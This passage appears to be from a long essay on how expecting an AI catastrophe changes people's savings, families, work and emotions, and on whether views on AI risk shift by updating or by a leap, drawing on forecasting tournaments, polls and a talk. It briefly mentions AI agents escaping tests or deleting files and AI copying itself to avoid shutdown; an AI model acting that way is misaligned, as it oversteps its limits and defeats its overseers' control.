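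Owen's views could shift in the opposite direction at the bank. When an AI agent there deletes a folder of mortgage applications, someone reports a bug and someone else fixes it. After a year of this, he might read about an agent that escaped from a test and wonder who forgot to set the permissions. Both have learned to notice something and may sometimes be right.

The pressures that Nick counted on would affect them too. Ruth would admire senior colleagues who expect disaster, and Owen would have a manager whose bonus depends on installing more agents. Each would spend the day talking as if the prevailing view at work were true. Davis cites research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words conflict with their thoughts. Someone who accepts a single dollar to argue for higher tuition fees may conclude that he supported them all along, because a dollar seems too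 little to lie for.

There is less evidence that this happens with AI than the comparison might suggest, and some participants' own accounts count against it. Carlsmith was persuaded by the argument years before the danger felt real to him. Bengio's earlier neglect of the danger fits the idea that a professional circle can make a risk easy to overlook, but he changed his mind without leaving the profession.

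These accounts are weak evidence about immersion because neither man was trying to measure how much his colleagues had influenced him. Accounts by people who have never worried about AI are probably even rarer.

A survey could easily mislead too. Suppose the staff of a safety organisation give an average probability of 0.4 that people will lose control of AI, and the staff of a software company give 0.03. Working at these places may have changed the employees' views, or worried people may have applied to one and unworried people to the other. People who stopped agreeing with their colleagues may also have left.

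A better study would question applicants before hiring decisions were made and include those who narrowly missed being hired. If both groups started at 0.25, and two years later those hired were at 0.4 and those rejected at 0.27, working there would have made a difference of about 0.13. Researchers could run the same study at a company that dismisses the risk. They would still have to find out whether the staff had learned something or their views had only drifted, perhaps by scoring both groups' predictions.

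Until someone does this, Ruth could borrow a precaution from Luhrmann, who spent her evenings with magicians but was writing for people who weren't magicians. One anthropologist isn't much evidence that the precaution works, but it would take little effort to try. Before she starts, Ruth could promise to give her malaria colleagues a monthly talk on her findings, where Femi would certainly ask how many of the deceptions were mistakes.

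## What changes in people who come to expect an AI catastrophe

Suppose Femi asks his questions every month, and Ruth still comes to believe there is a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill everyone within ten years. She would change some of her plans and probably be frightened. On Paul's definition, this is a transformative experience only if living with the belief teaches Ruth something she couldn't have known beforehand and changes what she cares about. Many alarming beliefs do neither. For example, a farmer who learns that his well is poisoned stops drinking from it, but he cares about his health just as he did before.

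### What the expectation is like

Ruth already knows what fear is like. Her new state may be most like that of someone with a fatal diagnosis. A post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (roughly, "They've stopped paying into social security and plan to spend all their savings"), describes an American woman who tearfully told her mother to stop saving because the future they had imagined no longer existed. The woman compared it to being diagnosed with incurable cancer. The comparison is imperfect, since a dying patient can expect her children to outlive her, and her friends don't usually dispute the diagnosis.

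For Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, the journalist Rob Price interviewed people in and around Silicon Valley about how AI had changed their lives. One of them, a Bay Area sex researcher known as Aella, said that she could not face the danger all at once, so she looked at it only in glimpses and grieved when she could.

Someone who has never lived like this probably can't know exactly what it is like, so the experience seems to meet Paul's epistemic condition. But a first taste of Vegemite meets it too, and Paul's argument also requires the unknown part to outweigh what a person can predict. Ruth can predict that the dread would be unpleasant and might disrupt her sleep. Its exact quality matters little to her, since she wouldn't adopt the belief for the sake of how it felt.

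### Stopping a pension at 50%

Whether Ruth would meet the personal condition depends partly on how one defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions changes in core preferences, life goals and the way a person moves through the world. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, also count a change in a core belief. By their definition, almost anyone who adopts the AI risk worldview qualifies immediately. But Paul's problem of whether to decide by present or future values arises only if those values change, so it matters more whether Ruth's preferences would change.

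Ruth's pension shows the difference. She valued saving at 10 if she lived to spend the money and spending it now at 4, and she had a 90% chance of reaching retirement. A 50% chance of catastrophe lowers that to 45%, so the expected value of saving falls from 9 to 4.5. She should still save, because 4.5 is slightly more than 4. With the same preferences, she should stop saving once the chance of catastrophe passes about 56%.

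Suppose two of her new colleagues, Hana and Ilse, also put the chance at 50% and have stopped saving. Hana thinks that even if people survive, there is a 50% chance that AI will make everyone so rich that pensions won't matter. Ilse no longer cares much about comfort in old age and would value a pension at only 4.

| | Value of a pension if she lives to need it | Value of saving now | Value of saving if AI turned out to be normal | Value of spending |
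|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 4.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Hana | 10 | 2.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Ilse | 4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4 |

Hana and Ilse have both stopped saving, and their bank statements look alike, but only Ilse's preferences have changed. If someone convinced them that AI was an ordinary technology, Hana would start saving again and Ilse wouldn't.

Most people don't have to choose between saving everything and saving nothing. Suppose Ruth is dividing a sum of money between now and retirement, and each doubling of what she spends in either period is worth the same to her. If q is her chance of living to retirement, she should save a share of

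q / (1 + q).

She saves 47% of the money when q is 0.9, and 31% when a 50% chance of catastrophe reduces q to 0.45. Even with an 80% chance of catastrophe, she would save about 15%.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong made the same point without algebra. *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), posted that November, asked whether other readers had stopped saving or begun working less. Both people who replied argued against doing either. One said that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case she has her whole life ahead of her. This commenter was trying to be more careful with money, to get through whatever strange times were coming.

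### Money and shelters

Some prominent people have stopped saving for retirement anyway. Soares, who thinks the odds are even worse than Ruth does, still has the retirement account he opened when he worked at Google, but Gioino reports that he hasn't paid into it for about ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, stopped saving in 2020, when he was 28. He told Price that he had a good deal of money, much of it from company shares, and planned to have less of it each year. He said he knew many other AI researchers who were doing the same.

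Both men already had some savings. By Ruth's formula, someone who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe and already has a third of her money in a pension shouldn't add to the pension. The men's conduct is therefore compatible with ordinary preferences about old age. It may also reflect changed preferences, but the reports don't show what either man would do if he stopped expecting a catastrophe.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a reason more like Hana's. He said on a podcast that he had stopped saving because he found it hard to imagine his money sitting in an account until he was 60, when the world would be very different. This reason doesn't depend on expecting anyone to die.

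Other people save more because they expect AI to change the world. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, saw the next few years as the last chance to build wealth for his children. Even Thorstad, who thinks the danger is tiny, had increased his savings because AI made the future uncertain. The second LessWrong commenter agreed that anyone who fears a permanent underclass has a reason to stay out of it, which is not a reason to save less.

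People who build shelters seem to have yet another future in mind. Price interviewed an AI safety researcher he calls Henry, who thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough within a few years to threaten everyone's survival. Henry was building a shelter to protect against engineered diseases, using a pressurised grow tent with air filters stacked in front of the intake. He expected it to cost less than $10,000, including three years' food. According to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, someone who warns of the apocalypse also sells a bunker for $39,000. The seller may be sincere, but he has a financial reason to sound alarming.

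People who prepare for an AI catastrophe want to stay alive, as they presumably did before they had heard of AI risk, but they differ over what might kill them. A tent with good filters might protect a family from a virus, but not from the kind of superintelligence MIRI describes, which would take the land the tent stands on. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team that they would build a bunker before releasing human-level AI. According to Fortune (2025), he expected governments to want the technology so badly that the scientists would need protection. In Northbrook, a suburb of Chicago, a neighbour of the columnist Neil Steinberg has begun storing freeze-dried food. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg wonders whether the neighbour expects AI to eat all the food.

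### Children, partners and work

Parents give the clearest examples of a new belief acting on an old preference. Molly Kinder, a mother of three who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on jobs, had just taken her children to school one morning in September 2026 when she read AI insiders' warnings about human extinction and stopped walking. In *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), Kinder says she reacted "as a mother", whose first task since her children were born had been to keep them alive. If this is right, parenthood had transformed her years earlier, and the warnings led her to believe that what she already cared about most might be in danger.

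People without children don't need new preferences to be alarmed either. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports three surveys in which 66% to 70% of American and Chinese participants said it would be bad if humans went extinct within the next hundred years. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. So most people who come to expect extinction already objected to it. For the others, caring about it might be a change of values. Someone could also go from mildly preferring that humanity survive to giving up everything else for it, and the surveys couldn't detect that change.

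Henry had vowed not to date so that he could devote himself fully to his work, and he was donating a third of his income to AI safety organisations. He might have stopped wanting a family, which would be a personal transformation, or he might just have been postponing one he still wanted.

Holly Elmore, who directs the protest group PauseAI, told Price that AI had contributed to her divorce. She and her husband, Ronny Fernandez, both thought AI was dangerous, but she wanted to mobilise the public against companies such as OpenAI, and he thought treating them as political enemies would backfire. Since they shared the fear, it can't by itself explain why they parted. Elmore said they had many other problems and that perhaps she shouldn't have married him. She also said her moral conviction had put her life's priorities in order and that she liked living that way. This change sounds more like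 Paul's personal transformation than a cancelled pension does, although it seems to have come from campaigning as well as from the belief.

Resignations are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gioino reports that Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two before. Soares suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead of leaving, but later said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored the advice. So two people who were equally afraid and wanted the same outcome could disagree about whether one of them should resign. A resignation letter also might not show whether an employee left because he had come to care less about money or prestige, which would be a deeper change, or because he had decided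 that he could do more good outside the company.

*Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually, and that some are harmful. Changing one's plans can lead to this kind of gradual transformation. A person who begins campaigning only because she wants to survive may, after five years, value the campaign and the company of other campaigners for their own sake. If Ruth is worried that what she cares about will change, she probably has more reason to watch how she acts on the belief than to fear the belief itself.

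### Anxiety and grief

Bengio told the writer Stephen Witt in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping when he thought about the future. *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025), citing Witt's article, reports that Bengio worried an AI would design a disease to wipe out humanity. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more people were bringing their fears about AI to therapists. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) found that one in four Americans is anxious about AI, but Thriveworks is a therapy company, and anxiety about AI can be a fear of losing a job rather than of a catastrophe.

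Jo's (2026) review for psychiatrists, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, separates fears about human survival from four other kinds of anxiety, which concern learning to use AI, losing one's job or role, being watched or judged by systems one can't control, and the boundary between humans and machines. Psychiatrists do not recognise any of these as a separate disorder. Jo treats them as a source of stress that can aggravate a person's existing problems, and considers the evidence of cause and effect limited.

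We can learn little from the available data about people who expect extinction. The best-known questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, has four parts, none of which is specifically about human survival. One study in Jo's review found that among 217 Romanian adults, those with more stress from AI technology also had more symptoms of anxiety, but differences in stress accounted for only about 12% of the differences in anxiety. The study measured everyone once, so people who were already anxious may have found new technology more stressful. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of existential anxiety in Saudi Arabia, but it also measured people only once, so it can't show whether anyone's mental health changed after they came to expect a catastrophe.

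Jo advises clinicians to ask whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. This is sensible when the patient is afraid of lifts, but with a fear of AI it requires the clinician to take a side in the dispute about AI. A clinician who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor would consider Ruth's 50% a distortion, and one who agreed with Soares might consider it optimistic. The security writer Nathan Hamiel (2026) judges Coxon without hesitation in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calling the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and saying Coxon has been breathing the factory's fumes. This is worthless as a diagnosis because many well-informed people share the belief. Clinicians can do better by following Jo's other suggestion, which is to look at the consequences. If Ruth can't sleep or stops seeing her friends, she needs help whether or not she is right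 about AI.

Some of the emotional effects are positive. Aella told Price that expecting the end was in some ways a relief, and that she had begun to hold wilder parties because there seemed no reason to wait. She was also exercising less, spending her savings, and taking more sleeping pills despite worrying that they cause dementia. Someone who expects to die soon has less reason to protect her brain for old age, so all of these changes could follow from her new belief without any change in her preferences. They would still be a serious mistake if she lived to be eighty.

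### High estimates and ordinary lives

Some people who expect a catastrophe change very little, and several whom Price met quoted C. S. Lewis to explain why. Lewis wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, it should find people doing sensible human things, such as working, bathing their children or playing tennis, and not huddled together thinking about bombs. Soares, a campaigner, mentioned the same essay but changed the line to "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

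Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many of the people who build AI fear it could severely damage or destroy humanity. Many of them keep building it anyway. They may think that they can make the technology safer from the inside, or that someone else would take their place, or they may simply like the work. Their fear could be sincere, but their decision to stay is weak evidence of how strong it is.

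Most people who tell pollsters that they fear extinction presumably go on living much as before, but nobody seems to have counted how many do. The evidence about savings, shelters and divorces is anecdotal, and reporters are much more likely to write about someone who fills a tent with dried food than about someone equally frightened who has done nothing.

The accountant may be both rational and sincere. If he thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe before he retires, then by Ruth's formula he should save about 46% of his money instead of 47%. Yet a 5% chance that everyone will die is horrifying, and he can truthfully say it worries him more than anything else. He may also not know what he could do about it. Fear tends to change people's lives when they can find something useful to do, or when they know others who are already doing it.

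### Losing a commitment

People committed to doing good can worry about losing that commitment as well as about acquiring it. Sebo and Paul write about effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In their example, an effective altruist is choosing between graduate school, law school and a career in finance, where she could earn millions and give them away. She fears that a few years among bankers would end her interest in giving, or persuade her that she needed more money for herself to do good. If that happened, she might not know whether she had heard better arguments or was making excuses for habits she had picked up at work.

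Sebo and Paul think that Ruth can't accurately assign any value to life as a banker, because she can't imagine it well enough. This seems less of a problem for an altruist than for a prospective parent. Ruth cares most about how much money she would give away and whether it would help anyone, and neither depends much on what banking is like. A bed net, for example, protects a child from malaria however Ruth feels about her job. Her feelings matter mainly because they affect how well she works and how long she stays.

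The altruist could try a summer internship. Sebo and Paul warn that it may not teach her much about the life unless it also changes her preferences. This is too pessimistic about many of the things she wants to know. She could learn in a month that she hates the hours without becoming any greedier. The warning is fairer when she wants to know how ten years of high pay would affect her, because a summer is too short to show her that.

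Effective altruists try to be impartial and not favour an opinion just because it is theirs, so it seems arbitrary for them to favour their present preferences over later ones if they expect to be at least as rational and well informed later. Sebo and Paul also ask whether an altruist should consider only the preferences she would have in the career she chooses. As an academic she might wish she were a lawyer, as a lawyer a banker, and as a banker an academic, so each career would give her a reason not to choose it. They suggest that altruists will tend to consider a wider range of preferences, including those of selves they will never become.

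For Ruth, this would mean considering the views of the future self who spends twenty more years on malaria as well as the one who moves to AI safety. That is a useful correction if she has imagined only the second. But the argument for giving the second self equal weight assumes that this self would be at least as rational as Ruth is now, which Ruth doubts.

Owen really did leave a bank, and going back would put him in the position of their altruist. Published accounts give him little idea of what to expect, because Young and the former believer who blamed three biases wrote mainly about their reasons. There is no systematic evidence about how people's lives change when they stop expecting a catastrophe. Owen would probably be relieved and might sleep better. He might also find it hard to care about mortgage software after years of thinking that he was helping to save the world, and he would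 see less of the friends he made in those years.

The stories of people who hold the view suggest why it could be hard to leave. Elmore's conviction had put her priorities in order, so without it she would presumably need another way to order them. Henry asked Price not to use his real name because people look down on those who prepare for disasters, especially if the disaster never comes. Thorstad said that clever, like-minded people in the Bay Area who live and work together and read the same forums often struggle to leave an extreme worldview about AI once they are immersed in it. He is a critic of that worldview, but people would have the same difficulty leaving it if it were correct.

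Former believers could also help show whether expecting a catastrophe changes what people care about. If someone stopped paying into a pension, put off having children and gave away a third of her income, a researcher could ask which of these choices she reversed after she stopped expecting a catastrophe. It would be too late to reverse some choices, and she might keep others out of habit. But if she started saving again and kept giving away as much as before, her years of worry had probably changed her values as well as her forecast.

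## Whether views on AI risk change by updating or by a leap

A former believer in AI risk who starts saving money again has at least changed her forecast. She updated if she learned something that lowered her estimate of the risk, and she made a leap if she came to interpret what she already knew about AI differently. Researchers have rarely tried to distinguish the two, but several studies of how people's views on AI risk change have some bearing on the question.

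### What each account predicts

Updating is easiest to recognise in odds. Suppose a discovery is five times as likely if people will lose control of AI as if they won't. Its likelihood ratio is then 5, and everyone who accepts that ratio should multiply their odds that people will lose control by 5, whatever those odds were before.

| Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
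| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | 5 to 999 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 0.83 |

If two people give a discovery the same weight, one who starts at a probability of 0.5 rises by 33 percentage points, while one who starts at 0.001 rises by less than half a point. So a sceptic who barely changes their view after hearing a good argument isn't necessarily being stubborn.

People who update should also change their views less if they have heard the evidence before, and they should be able to predict how a piece of evidence would affect their views. Femi, for example, could have predicted that his probability would be 0.1 after a report of escaped AI agents.

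Suppose he rereads the same report six months later, interprets it as Greta does, and arrives at 0.5. The report hasn't changed, so he has leapt. He would also have leapt if he changed his mind about his pension, his employer and the government in one week without learning anything new about them, or if he began to consider dangers he had never thought of. In all these cases, what he said beforehand would no longer predict his reactions.

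The size of a change in someone's view doesn't reliably show whether they updated or made a leap. Very strong evidence can move a person's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 in an afternoon, and a person can adopt new standards too gradually to notice. A change of standards isn't always a leap either, because a rival view's better forecasting record can justify the change by the old standards.

### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

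In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. About half were specialists in dangers such as pandemics and AI, and the rest were "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other as well as for forecasting well. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the participants disagreed most about AI, and that months of debate, totalling millions of words, brought their views hardly any closer.

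Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about dates too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people would be.

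Part of the puzzle may come from measuring changes in percentage points, since someone who starts at 0.1% can accept a strong argument and still reach only 0.5%. But each side also learned that many capable people disagreed with it, which should have counted as some evidence against its view.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and both groups learned to summarise the other side's arguments well. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives each group's median estimates of the chance that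 AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

| Group | Before | After | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | × 1.2 |
| Worried specialists | 25% | 20% | × 0.75 |

By the end of the project, the worried group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. If both groups had learned the same facts and agreed on how much those facts mattered, they would have moved in the same direction. Instead, they moved slightly towards each other, which might mean that each took the other's opinion into account a little. However, many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project. Six of the worried specialists became less worried, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. That sounds like ordinary updating, since they had learned that society was responding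 better than they had expected.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds about AI risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried specialist by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups also thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by then.

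AI may not be unusual in this respect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveys researchers who had worked on joint studies with their opponents. About 34% said at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their theories, but often understood better when each theory held.

### Whose forecasts came true

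The tournament was a larger version of the prediction contest between Ruth and her friend. By September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Judging by this question alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the specialists by almost 4 to 1.

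Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Their accuracy also had no clear relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. So Ruth's test is good in principle, but it hasn't yet shown which camp to trust about the distant future.

The superforecasters' record on AI has been worse since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. A sceptic should therefore expect powerful AI sooner than he did. This should raise his estimate of the risk of catastrophe only if he also thinks that powerful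 AI would be dangerous.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel, and in 2026 it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The panel answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers of people who responded both times.

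| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts had, revised their views about twice as much, and the gap between the two groups halved, as we would expect if people were updating. Most people moved by less than one level on the scale, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. A few of those who moved further may have leapt to a new view, but averages can't show this, and the scale measures how much AI will matter rather than how dangerous it will be.

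### Readings and talks

A randomised experiment is the best way to test whether an argument changes people's minds. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI or studied it at graduate level, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, who wrote mostly about other technologies; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

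The warnings made no statistically significant difference. Only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and few people change their views on existential risk that quickly.

Field thinks the experts hold two worldviews, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an uncontrollable agent, and suggests that this is why the readings had so little effect. But the beliefs in each worldview are only loosely connected. For example, people who thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about were more likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only 0.33. People can evidently hold some of these beliefs without the rest, so they may also be able to change them one at a time.

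Field also suggests that many sceptics simply don't know the arguments. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself and gain resources, and those who knew it less well tended to be less worried. This pattern could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Ignorance may not be the whole explanation, since the sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject with the institute hardly changed their views.

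A talk at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have had more effect. Soares summarised his and Yudkowsky's book in 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised objections, and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people already knew.

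| Previous familiarity | People | Rose | Fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern fits updating, because an argument should move people less if they have heard it before. Someone who goes from 50% to 70% has multiplied her odds by 2.3, which is a reasonable response to a good argument she hadn't heard. But newcomers may also be easier to impress because they don't know the objections. The "expert" figure comes from only two people who became less worried.

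The audience had also chosen to come and was unusually worried from the start, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much the same people would have moved after an hour on some other subject. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who also wrote up the results with one other person. The survey offered only seven ranges of probability, some 20 points wide, so a person who went from 45% to 55% counted as unchanged.

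People also became more confident in their estimates, and those who became more worried tended to gain the most confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a further sign of updating, but it is weak evidence, because someone who had changed their view by a leap would probably also report that things were now clearer.

A better-controlled experiment on another subject gives more reason to think that facts can change entrenched views. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports on conversations between an AI system and people who believed conspiracy theories. When the system gave them facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade them, their belief fell by about 12 points, or a little over half a standard deviation. It fell by about as much when the system did try to persuade them. Conversations half as long worked just as well. The effect was clearly smaller only when researchers told the system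 to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument.

If even conspiracy theorists respond mostly to facts, people with strong views about AI may do so too. But conspiracy theories are usually about past events, so there are documents to check. Predictions about AI risk can't yet be checked against a record of what happened.

### Whether the public changed its mind

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026 Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. News organisations around the world reported both warnings. In mid-September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)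 gave a figure ten points higher than YouGov's. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

The pollsters asked different questions, so these three percentages could have risen steeply even if the public hadn't changed its mind. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance would deny that it is likely, might well fear that it could happen, and would probably say she was concerned.

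Even if alarm did rise, it isn't obvious what people had learned. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) finds it unclear why Hubinger's post hit such a nerve, since insiders such as Hinton had been saying similar things since 2023. This resembles Carlsmith's description of people who become frightened by something they could have known already. But many people were probably hearing the warning for the first time, which would be a reason to update. An employee giving up a job at Anthropic to make the warning would also be a reason, since that is better evidence than an employee merely stating it.

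Few of these worried people seem to have adopted a whole worldview. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about its use in science. The Quinnipiac pollsters found people much more worried about humans using AI to harm each other than about AI as a threat in itself. To learn whether anyone's views had changed by a leap, pollsters would need to question the same people before and after an event, and ask them beforehand how they would respond to it.

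### Why a leap might be necessary

The best argument that some people would have to leap is that the two sides start from different observations and have no agreed way to weigh them. The sceptics in the institute's project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both observations are true, but neither establishes how much weight it should get in the case of AI.

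Similarly, *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. In a forum discussion of it, a critic replies that there are very many decades in which somebody might first build superintelligence, so the chance for any particular decade should be very small. The first estimate is based on what we can rule out and the critic's on how often such things happen, and no experiment can show which to consider first.

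The sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. The worried participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. One of Field's respondents complained that a warning offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extending trends on a graph, because the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Adding a step to the argument or a point to the graph won't persuade people who hold these objections.

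The same dispute arose over a public debate in June 2023, in which Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI threatens human existence and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. In a forum discussion titled *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one participant distinguished rules of thumb from logical arguments. "The sun will rise in the east because it always has" is a rule of thumb, whereas an explanation of how the Earth rotates is an argument. Another participant said that the line between them isn't clear, and that some arguments that AI will cause extinction could also be rules of thumb. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about AI if one trusts only explanations and the other trusts only track records.

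Harford doubts that it makes sense to give a probability of doom. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters more accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction afterwards. Harford also describes planners at a computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even if their forecast was perfectly accurate, they could not have learned from it that people would want laptops and games consoles rather than the company's mainframes. On this view, Ruth's friend wants her to treat a question as numerical when she may have good reason not to, which is different from asking her to change a number from 0.1 to 0.6. Evidence about AI can't settle whether she should treat the question that way.

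### How far people can get without one

Moving between distant starting points takes less of a leap than it seems. If a sceptic at 0.1% met four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, his credence would rise to 0.5%, 2.4%, 11% and then 38%. It would pass that of the median worried specialist without any change in his standards. Four such pieces may be hard to find, since five reports of the same incident would not be independent, but the gap can be closed. The experts' own uncertainty also makes it smaller. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Many experts presumably already give some credence to futures that their opponents expect.

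The distrust of long arguments is a more serious obstacle, but part of it can also be put in numbers. If an argument for catastrophe has five steps that must all be true, someone who gives each step a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while someone who gives each step 0.4 gets about 1%. They can compare their estimates step by step to find where they differ most. If the sceptic also thinks that long arguments usually contain an unnoticed mistake, he can lower his result further, and check that belief against arguments about earlier technologies.

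The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, though theoretical arguments seldom had. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AI would match human abilities, or transform the world, by 2070. If AI advances that far, they can become much more worried by updating as they said they would.

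Worried people can become calmer in the same way. The institute uses two imaginary participants to show how informative its better questions were. One starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would divide her odds by 5 and bring her down to 6.2%. Otherwise she would rise to 29.7%. The other is a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming answer, which would multiply his odds by about 3.5 and bring him up to 3.4%. Otherwise he would fall to 0.4%. Real participants also committed to figures like these, so researchers can check in 2030 whether they kept to them. A sceptic who had committed to 3.4% but rose to 40% would need to name something else he had learned.

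The two sides agree on a good deal. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction, such as a huge fall in population or well-being, the sceptics put the risk at 30% and the worried group at 40%. This agreement is partly superficial, because the sceptics expected humans to remain the main force in the world until about 2450 and the worried group only until 2045. But it shows that many sceptics doubted that the danger would come soon more than they doubted that it existed.

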